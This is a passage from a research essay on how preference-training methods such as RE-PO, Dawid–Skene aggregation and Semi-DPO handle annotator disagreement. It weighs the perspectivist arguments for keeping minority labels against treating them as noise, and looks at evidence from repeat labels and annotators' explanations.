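The dissenters end up with a reliability of one half, like the three people in the example above. As their reliability falls, the model discounts their labels and becomes more confident in the majority's choice, which lowers their reliability further. Real training takes small steps on small batches and may stop long before their reliability reaches one half.

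RE-PO's reported gains reach 7 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate, for example, rose from 28.5% with ordinary DPO to 35.5%. That result used an initial reliability of 0.9, and with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 the win rate was only about 31%. Label smoothing, a much simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of eight comparisons on this measure.

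These main experiments also show little about human annotators. The data did not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as if they came from one person. The Llama-3-8B dataset's name includes ArmoRM, a reward model, which suggests that a model chose the winners.

The more relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B, with similar gains under a different AI judge. RE-PO gave most annotators a final reliability near 1, but some ended much lower whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, people "whose labels are systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". People with a steady minority view would fit that description at least as well as careless ones.

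Cao and colleagues checked the reliability estimates by adding random errors to a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the true error rate. Random errors are independent, so this test could not show how RE-PO handles groups that disagree. Some of the labels RE-PO rejected do look like mistakes. In one case, a prompt asked for a single category number, and the response labeled as better gave the number followed by a long series of unrelated problems. RE-PO estimated a 4% probability that this label was correct.

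### Contested pairs that become ties

A method that allows ties can leave contested pairs out of training instead of picking a winner. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the full Dawid–Skene model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with three possible true answers for each pair, namely that one response is better, that the other is better, or that they tie, and removed the ties before training.

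Their method classified 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under simple pooling of the votes. The tie category doesn't separate indifference from an even split between strong opinions. Removing a contested pair is still milder than relabeling it, because removal discards the majority's choice along with the minority's and doesn't push the language model toward either.

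Contested pairs that remain get less weight, depending on how evenly the votes split after adjusting for annotator reliability. If all annotators are equally reliable, a 7–3 pair gets a weight of 0.56 and a unanimous pair 0.88, so the contested pair keeps almost two thirds of the influence of a unanimous one. The confidence weighting used by Afzali and colleagues reduces the influence of uncertain pairs much more.

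On MultiPref, the full method raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The latent-truth step alone reached 37.5%, and the weights alone reached 35.8%. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave 36.1%, so the benefit doesn't come only from dropping pairs that people found hard. But the latent-truth step both changes labels and removes pairs, and no experiment separated the two effects.

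The gains on HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. They found systematic differences between positions, and the method still improved most scores. If the positions don't correspond to people, part of the improvement must come from something other than identifying reliable annotators.

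Huang and colleagues write that the latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves as a statistical summary of conflicting labels. This is a fair defense of the estimate, since any system that gives one response has to combine preferences somehow. It is a weaker defense of the reliability scores, because one can summarize opinions without rating people by how closely they match the summary, let alone giving less weight to the votes of those who differ on every other question.

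### Minority taste as noise

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly groups annotators' errors with "valid but niche preferences that conflict with majority standards", calling both "minority samples". Its method, Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, reduces the influence of both.

The researchers illustrate valid minority taste with two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Of 25 people they asked, 18 preferred the left picture and 7 preferred the right, which the dataset's annotator had also chosen. By their own account, the annotator's label expresses a legitimate preference, and it is the kind of label that the method is meant to suppress.

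The method scores each label using several snapshots of the image model from different points in training. It calculates

$$u = s \times c, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u},$$

where $c$ is high when the snapshots disagree with the label, $s$ is high when their predictions vary, and $k_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k_1 = 10$, which Zhang and colleagues used for the smaller of their two models, a score of 0.1 halves a label's influence. They call the two parts "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are snapshots of one model. No information about the people who labeled the data enters the score.

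Zhang and colleagues added $s$ to catch differences of taste, because they thought confidence alone would catch only mistakes. But their evidence that minority labels do harm comes from reversing labels at random. Reversing 20% of them lowered the average score on ImageReward, a reward model for images, from 0.16 to 0.00 and cancelled about half the gain from preference training. A randomly reversed label is an error by construction, so the experiment shows that errors are harmful but leaves open whether minority taste is. They acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from random reversals.

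On the original labels, the method raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.87 to 0.95 for the larger SDXL. But ImageReward is trained on pooled preferences, so it favors majority taste, as the gold reward models do, and the gain doesn't show that the suppressed labels were mistakes.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, use the word "noise" even more broadly. They point out that one image may have better composition while the other has finer detail or matches the prompt more closely. A single label hides such trade-offs, and they treat the resulting conflicts as label noise. Their method, Semi-DPO, keeps a human label only if five reward models all agree with it.

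In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, 176,999 of 851,293 pairs (about 21%) passed this filter. The method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* ignores the human labels on the other pairs. The image model trains on the pairs that passed, assigns pseudo-labels to the rest, and retrains on those it is confident about. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

Five independent judges that each matched the human label 73% of the time would all match it on about 21% of pairs, so the 21% should not be read as the share of labels that are correct. The filter also removes labels that reflect how people weigh trade-offs. Someone who cares more about composition than detail, and picks the image with the better composition, has not made a mistake.

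Some of the evidence for Semi-DPO doesn't depend on taste. GenEval checks whether images contain the right objects in the right colors and numbers. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Semi-DPO scored 47.3% and ordinary DPO training scored 43.0%. With SDXL, the scores were 58.4% and 58.0%, and ordinary DPO did better on color, shape and texture in another test of prompt-following. So replacing most of the human labels helped the smaller model follow instructions. These tests measure only how well a model follows instructions, so its scores can improve even as it loses a minority's taste.

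### Models with more than one truth

Defenders of latent-truth models can reply that the method is sound if it allows for more than one truth. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists and psychologists developed in the 1980s, uses similar reasoning to recover a group's shared beliefs from its members' answers and to estimate how well each person knows them. Researchers first check whether a single set of shared answers can explain who agrees with whom. Later versions allow several cultures, each with its own set of answers, and estimate which culture each person belongs to.

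In the example with ten annotators, a model with two keys would put the seven and the three in separate groups. Everyone would then have an accuracy of $21/22$, and the 10 contested pairs would each have two true answers. There are about a million possible second keys and about a thousand ways to assign ten people to two groups. Even after a penalty for this freedom, the two-key explanation is tens of millions of times as probable as the one-key explanation. With enough overlapping labels, a consistent minority is easy to find if the model allows for one.

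A second answer key could still reflect a bad habit shared by a group of annotators, so someone would have to look at what those annotators have in common, or ask them.

Community-based aggregation models for crowdsourced labels group annotators who have similar confusion matrices, which helps when each person has labeled only a few items. They usually don't solve the problem, because in their standard form they still assume that each item has one true label. They would therefore treat the three dissenters as a community of unreliable annotators.

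There are also versions for preference training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which chooses the model that minimizes the largest regret of any subgroup. A group's regret is how much worse it fares than it would under the model that suits it best. In the grief example, if everyone has the same amount at stake, this rule would make the model gentle half the time and blunt the other half. The 30% would have as much influence as the 70%, which protects the minority well but may seem unfair to the majority.

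Another reply is to keep every annotator's view and correct only the labels that don't fit it. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (Jinadu and Ding, 2023) defines an incorrect label as one "that the annotator would not typically ascribe to a sample", which is nearly the same as a label error. Its network predicts each annotator's labels separately, so a person can consistently differ from everyone else without being wrong.

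To find slips, they rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before memorizing exceptions. A label with a high loss early in training is therefore suspect, and the usual remedy is to replace part of it with the network's own guess. Jinadu and Ding found that on subjective data high loss also goes with minority opinions, so the usual remedy could erase them. They added a setting, $\psi$, that controls how strongly the network's guess counts:

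$$\text{loss} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \psi\, w\, L_{\text{guess}},$$

where $w$ is the estimated chance that a label is wrong.

Jinadu and Ding tested this on posts that 18 trained annotators had labeled as hateful or not hateful. Raising $\psi$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the variance of the predictions across annotators from 14.4% to 13.0%, so a higher $\psi$ does increase agreement at the expense of diversity. Accuracy on individual annotators' labels was highest at $\psi = 0.5$, where it reached 63.8%, compared with 59.5% and 58.7% at the two ends. On a second dataset, about emotions, accuracy hardly changed. They have no systematic way to choose $\psi$, and the value that gives the highest accuracy may not be the one that removes annotators' mistakes while preserving their differences of opinion.

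The loss is also a weak signal of whether a label is a minority opinion. For one annotator of the hate-speech data, 55% of the low-loss labels matched the majority, compared with 49% of the high-loss labels. The experiment did not test whether annotators would withdraw their original high-loss labels.

Correcting labels within each annotator requires many labels from the same person, and finding more than one true answer also requires different people to label some of the same items. The public HH-RLHF data meets neither requirement, so researchers can't use these methods to tell whether the labels that self-training overrode came from careless annotators or a consistent minority.

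## The case for treating disagreement as information

Latent-truth models estimate the right answer from conflicting labels. Perspectivists want researchers to keep annotators' differing labels and model them, for three main reasons. The predictive argument is that disagreement carries information that improves models. The epistemic argument is that some questions have no single correct answer. The political argument is that merging labels means deciding whose judgment counts.

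### From crowd truth to an end in itself

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*, using medical text. They asked crowd workers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a skin-hardening disease. Some workers chose "side effect" and others "cause", and experts could not decide between the two either. By contrast, all the workers agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus.

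Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement measures how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. They replaced each sentence's single label with a score for every possible relation, based on how many workers chose it. The pattern of choices stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all be right. She still accepts a single truth where people overwhelmingly agree, as on the capital of Italy.

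Perspectivists differ over how long to keep annotators' labels separate. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call an approach weak if researchers collect many labels per item and then merge them, and strong if they keep all the labels through training or testing. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) associates the weak version with the belief that a correct answer exists and lists Dawid–Skene among its methods. Under either definition, a weak perspectivist can use a latent-truth model.

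Weak perspectivism gives minority views little protection. In a longer version of the same paper, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) describe a method that collects at least 12 labels per item, keeps the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discards the item. With 12 labels and the usual 5% threshold, at least 10 people must agree. If 70% of people prefer the gentle response, about 25 of the 100 grief pairs would reach that level of agreement. The method would mark "gentle" as better in virtually all of those and discard the other 75 or so, so the training data would again look unanimous.

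Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) make the most demanding version of this case in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers first treated disagreement as noise, then as a signal that could improve performance, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the variety of human values. The last step matters for self-training because once researchers value disagreement as an end in itself, better model performance without it is no longer a reason to give it up.

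### Does keeping disagreement improve models?

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested the predictive argument on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The standard model learned only the majority label for each post. The alternative, a shared language model with a separate output for each annotator, learned each person's labels and then took a vote among its 18 predictions.

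Both models then predicted the majority label on new posts. The alternative scored 59.5 and the standard model 57.3 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. Sharing across annotators was essential, because 18 separate models scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a separate model.

The advantage did not clearly carry over to Reddit posts labeled for six emotions, where the alternative did better on two emotions and worse on four. After the researchers removed annotators with few labels, it did better on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

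Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent when different people rate each post. Two posts can contain the same phrase and get opposite labels because one group found it hateful and the other didn't. A model trained on each annotator's labels separately can learn each person's standard instead. This explanation could hold even if the outvoted annotators were wrong.

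The spread of the 18 predictions tracked real disagreement between people more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did, and this also held for nearly all the emotion data. A moderation system could use the spread to send contested posts to a person.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used information about annotators to predict their individual ratings. Each text in their data had five ratings, from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive). One model took only the text as input, while others also took a short description of the annotator's background, the annotator's answers to survey questions about online content, or both.

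| Information given to the model | Average error on individual ratings | Average error on the variance among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Text and background | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.78 |

This is good evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic, because random slips would not depend on who was rating. But a systematic difference can still come from a shared misunderstanding. The comparison also favors the models given information about the raters, since the text-only model had no information about which five people had rated a text. The survey answers helped as much as demographic details, so researchers may not need to ask about sensitive characteristics.

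Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They trained three versions of the same language model on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. One version learned the majority label and another learned the proportions of the votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to reach an answer.

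| | Majority labels | Vote proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labeled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that the problem lies in the labels and that changes to training cannot fix it is stronger than their experiment supports. They measure accuracy against the majority label, so when annotators split two to one on a post, a model can lose points for agreeing with the third annotator. As they acknowledge, averaging 106 outputs also merges views that the model had learned separately. The more useful result is that a model trained on individual labels was less confident when it got a contested post wrong.

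That finding matters for confidence weighting, which reduces the influence of contested pairs only if the labeling model has low confidence in its labels for them. A model trained on individual annotators' choices can learn which pairs divide people, but one trained on majority votes is more likely to be confident about those pairs.

Keeping disagreement helps models predict individual annotators' labels and recognize contested cases, but its benefit for predicting the majority label is small and unreliable. Plank found in 2022 that learning directly from unmerged labels had shown more promise for images than for language, where evidence was scarce. The success of self-training could therefore weaken a case for keeping disagreement that rests only on prediction, because discarding dissent may work just as well when the goal is a high score from a judge trained on pooled preferences. Mostafazadeh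 Davani and colleagues warn of a similar danger in their own method, since a developer could raise its accuracy on majority labels by giving less weight to annotators who often dissent.

### Questions without a single answer

Low agreement doesn't prove that a question lacks a right answer. Basile and colleagues cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which experts' chance-corrected agreement on the grade was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Patients would not conclude that every grade was equally valid. The experts may have disagreed because they lacked information or because the grading categories were vague.

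The epistemic argument needs a stronger condition, that people could know the relevant facts, understand the question and still reasonably give different answers. Xu and colleagues cite an example of this from a task that looks objective. Researchers asked 100 people whether "Technological advances generally come in waves" implies "Advances in electronics come in waves". Eighty-two answered that it does, 17 that it neither implies nor contradicts it, and one that it contradicts it. The 17 "neither" answers are defensible, because a general pattern need not hold in every field. The single vote for contradiction is hard to explain except as a mistake. One item can therefore contain both legitimate disagreement and error, and neither a majority vote nor the proportions alone can tell them apart.

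Aroyo and Welty go much further, claiming that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support this. The workers disagreed about what the sentence expressed, but whether gadolinium causes the disease is still a medical fact. In another example, a sentence mentioned a doctor who had identified "the relationship" between hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as expressing causation because they knew that hemophilia causes the disease. Crowd workers read the sentence literally and correctly marked no relation, since it didn't state that one caused the other.

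Most recent perspectivists limit their claim to evaluative tasks. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, strong perspectivists accept that factual tasks have a ground truth, but for evaluative tasks they study the distribution of answers itself.

HateXplain provides some evidence that people can apply different standards to the same text. Its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that people split between hateful and offensive. For pairs of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Some annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

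This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, although a misclick or a misunderstood definition would also leave the highlights unchanged. Muhumuza and colleagues add that 42.6% of disputed posts in the test set were split between hateful and offensive, and take this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for hate. That is only moderately more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. "Offensive" also lies between the other two categories, so ordinary mistakes would often involve it.

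### Whose judgment counts

The political argument doesn't depend on better predictions or on questions having no correct answer. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that "ground truth" is the product of choices about whom to ask, what options to offer and how to merge the answers. They criticize statistical models, such as latent-truth models, that treat people as noisy sensors. Their review is interpretive and does not measure how many labels would change if those choices were different.

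Labeling hate speech by majority vote can discard the judgments of the people it targets. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it. Suppose a group makes up 10% of annotators and five people, drawn at random, rate each text. The group's members will form a majority less than 1% of the time, so they will almost always be outvoted if the other annotators disagree with them. About 59% of texts will have no rater from the group, and keeping every label doesn't help with those texts. Fleisig and colleagues therefore predict which group a text targets and how its members would rate it. Their model was 22% better than the baseline at predicting those ratings.

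They give two reasons for listening to the targeted group, with different implications. The first is that the group's members have relevant experience. This assumes that some judgments about harm are better informed than others, so it is compatible with a latent-truth model that gives more weight to the people who know most. The second is that the group's members bear the consequences, which would justify giving them a greater say even if they predicted harm no better than anyone else.

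A similar concern applies to language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. If people also split 60 to 40 on length and formality, and the three preferences are independent, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three, so most people would be outvoted on at least one.

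Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, which states that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She admits that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but it still supports her more modest point that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgment.

That point applies to perspectivist methods too. Giving every annotator equal weight favors the groups most common in the pool, and giving an affected group extra weight requires someone to decide who is affected. The political argument therefore gives stronger support for making developers disclose and defend their rule than for any particular rule. Self-training does poorly by that standard, because a weak annotator's labels override people's without anyone deciding that those people's views should count for less.

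Having people check the pseudo-labels may not restore those views. Munir and colleagues found repeated evidence that annotators who review a model's suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones, since disagreeing takes more effort. Workers may also give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. In both cases, the labels would show more agreement than there is.

### Objections and replies

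Perspectivists mostly concede that some tasks have right answers. Weak perspectivists collect several labels because a vote or discussion is more likely to find the right answer than a single annotator is. Strong perspectivists claim that more than one label can be right, but only for evaluative tasks. Someone still has to decide which tasks are evaluative, and people can disagree about that too.

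A sincere, stable view can still be mistaken or harmful. An annotator who consistently prefers responses with dangerous medical advice will never withdraw those labels, so they count as legitimate disagreement, but nobody should train a model to follow them. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators would have labeled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels are valid for their time. But a change of opinion can also correct a mistake, and a theory that treats every label as valid for its time cannot account for such corrections.

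One reply is to preserve variation only within limits. Gârbacea proposes that models adapt to individuals while keeping the same safety constraints for everyone. This is sensible, but someone must still set the limits, and some of the strongest disagreements are about cases near those limits. Another reply is that keeping a label doesn't require acting on it. Researchers can record that 10% of annotators preferred the dangerous advice, and developers can still keep the model from giving it.

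Keeping every label also means keeping careless ones, and perspectivists have no complete solution. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and add that researchers don't yet know when it is possible. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for disagreeing over them. They then exclude workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers.

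In the earlier example of ten annotators, this rule would probably keep the three dissenters because they always agree with each other. But it would also keep a group that shares a bad habit, and it could exclude someone with a considered view that nobody else in the pool holds.

Collecting enough labels is expensive too. At 12 labels per pair, the roughly 119,000 labels in HH-RLHF would cover fewer than 10,000 pairs. Plank hypothesizes that richer labels might allow models to learn from fewer examples.

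Finally, a deployed model must give one response. Weak perspectivists merge the labels before training, while strong perspectivists can merge at the end, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do. Merging at the end lets developers change the merging rule later or use different rules in different places. Relabeling a dataset removes that freedom unless someone keeps the original labels.

Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but also publishes dissenting opinions. A model could likewise give one answer and explain where people disagree. This works well for a policy question but less well for the grieving user, who probably doesn't want to read that 30% of people would have been blunter.

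### Which preference pairs the arguments cover

Mostafazadeh Davani, Fleisig, Muhumuza and their colleagues studied judgments of single texts, so applying their findings to preference pairs requires some extrapolation. The arguments seem to apply unevenly.

| What the pair turns on | Predictive | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Split votes can flag doubtful labels | Rarely applies | Applies mainly to whose expertise counts |
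| Safety | Best supported, by analogy with hate speech | Applies to acceptable risk | Strong, because some groups bear more of the harm |
| Tone | Plausible if the model knows the user | Usually applies | Applies, but with lower stakes |
| Values | Plausible if the model knows the user | Usually applies | Strong |

Relabeling is easiest to defend for questions of fact. If one response gives the wrong boiling point of water, an annotator who prefers it has probably made a mistake, and a model that reverses the label overrides no legitimate opinion. In safety, the case for relabeling and the case for preserving disagreement each apply to part of the same question. Whether a dose of a drug is dangerous is a matter of fact, but how much risk an adult may choose to take is partly a matter of values.

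The epistemic argument is strong for tone, but the political one is weaker because a style the user dislikes does little harm in any one conversation. That harm can still add up for someone who always gets a style they dislike. Both arguments are strong for contested moral and political questions, because a majority of annotators has no special authority over what millions of users should read.

Many pairs belong in more than one row. Xu and colleagues describe a MultiPref pair in which a user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response answers no, and the other calls it an open question. They treat the annotators' split as legitimate variation in content preferences. But the second response may be more accurate, in which case the annotator who chose the first made a factual mistake. Or that annotator may have known the question was open and wanted a direct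 answer anyway. The label is the same in both cases, and HH-RLHF, like most preference datasets, does not record annotators' reasons.

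## Separating mistakes from differing judgments

Researchers can't tell from one label whether the annotator made a mistake, had no real preference, or meant what they marked. They can learn more by asking the same person to label the item again or to explain their choice.

### Asking the same person twice

In the example of the grieving user, 70 of 100 annotators chose the gentle response. If random slips caused that split, a person who labeled the same pair twice would give the same answer 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If firm views caused it, they would give the same answer every time. The real rate falls in between, because even people with firm views sometimes misclick.

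Asking again only the people whose labels the weak annotator overruled would be more revealing. If all thirty who chose the blunt response did so by mistake, only 30% of them would choose it again, whereas nearly all of them would if they all meant it.

Repeat labels from the same annotator are rare, though. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) points out that most annotation work assumes labels are stable, although people's judgments often change over time. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers seldom report how often annotators agree with themselves.

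*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives one of the few figures for preference pairs. Participants compared two chatbot responses to their own questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. The table's last two columns apply Gordon and colleagues' correction to a hypothetical 70/30 split.

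| First answer | Chose the same response again | Implied slip rate | A 70/30 split becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% | 98/2 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% | 79/21 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% | 83/17 |

At the overall rate, the 30 labels for the blunt response would consist of about 13 sincere choices and 17 slips by people who prefer the gentle one. Each explanation of self-training would then fit roughly half of the overruled labels.

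That estimate is very rough. With only 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the corrected split between unanimity and 76/24. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so the table probably overstates slips. But the researchers chose pairs whose responses differed substantially, and people may be less consistent on the close pairs common in many preference datasets.

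The correction also assumes that everyone has a preference. Suppose 40% of people firmly prefer the gentle response and the other 60% choose at random. The labels would split 70/30, and people would repeat their choice 70% of the time. The correction would imply that 18% of people prefer bluntness, although nobody does. Recording the strength of each preference helps, because people who don't care will probably mark "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the slight preferences hard to distinguish from coin flips and tested its reward model only on the strong ones.

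Steady differences between people produce the opposite pattern, in which each person's ratings are consistent but different people's ratings disagree. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found this in ratings of how similar two responses were. Annotators gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were rating similarity rather than preference, but the results show that low agreement doesn't have to come from carelessness.

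### Four kinds of answer

An unstable answer isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer.

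| Kind | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but answered anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
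| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Train on it and preserve differences |

Most artifacts are label errors, and non-attitudes are indifferent choices that annotators would neither withdraw nor defend. Constructed preferences are harder to classify. When a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have sincerely held each view at the time.

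In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

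These proportions describe only answers that changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. In one case, they counted an annotator's scores of 100 and 50 for the same polite reply to a user's thanks for advice as a non-attitude, but the annotator may have been rating how good the advice was.

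For safety judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Another pair is less clearly equivalent, because one prompt was about how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other was a request for detailed steps without that condition. In a different pair, the researchers treated a stated safety purpose as a good reason for a lower harm rating.

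### Carelessness or attention to context

To measure inconsistency across PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings of the same size}}.$$

The ratio is 0 if the annotator gives every prompt in the theme the same score, and about 1 if the scores vary as much within the theme as in a random selection.

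This ratio can't distinguish carelessness from attention to context. Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about weapons and five everyday prompts, and both give all the everyday prompts a 10. The first gives all the weapons prompts a 90, from a question about knife laws to a request for a bomb recipe, and has a ratio of 0 for that theme. The second scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to the danger, and has a ratio of 0.88. The second annotator looks almost random by this measure, even if they would give the same scores again. Repeating the prompts would show whether their scores are consistent, but the ratio doesn't use repeats.

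Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that it shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

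The flips come from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and the combined 28 flips are 18.7% of them, whereas 17 is 18.6% of about 91. The published percentage may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case the filter itself flipped about 11%. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also flip some close votes, but the simulations didn't include this control.

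The filter mostly removes people who consider the prompts less harmful, because annotators with lower average harm ratings tended to be more inconsistent (a correlation of −0.65). It doesn't seem to remove any demographic group more than others. Race, gender, age, education, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 annotators, though small effects could have gone undetected.

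Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend toward permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything in a sensitive theme as very harmful has little room to vary, while a more permissive person may draw finer distinctions. If so, the filter removes a legitimate view on the question the annotators were answering. The researchers also found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so simple inattention is a less likely explanation. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

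### Asking for the reason

Repeat labels also fail to catch an annotator who misreads a task the same way each time. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such mistakes by having annotators explain their labels and later review the explanations. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

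1. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, for a total of 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. This is very close to defining an error as a label that its annotator would withdraw on reflection.

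Annotators upheld 89% of the explanations they had written. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If one label per item means full agreement, about a third of the disagreement was due to error. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items, so these shares may not apply to other data.

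Majority opinion would have been a poor substitute for the annotators' review of their own explanations. One item stated that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and asked whether it could cost as much as $5. An annotator had marked this as a contradiction and later rejected their own reasoning, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. More often, the majority rejected explanations that their writers still accepted. Of 153 explanations for the "neither" label that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only because most of the other annotators rejected them.

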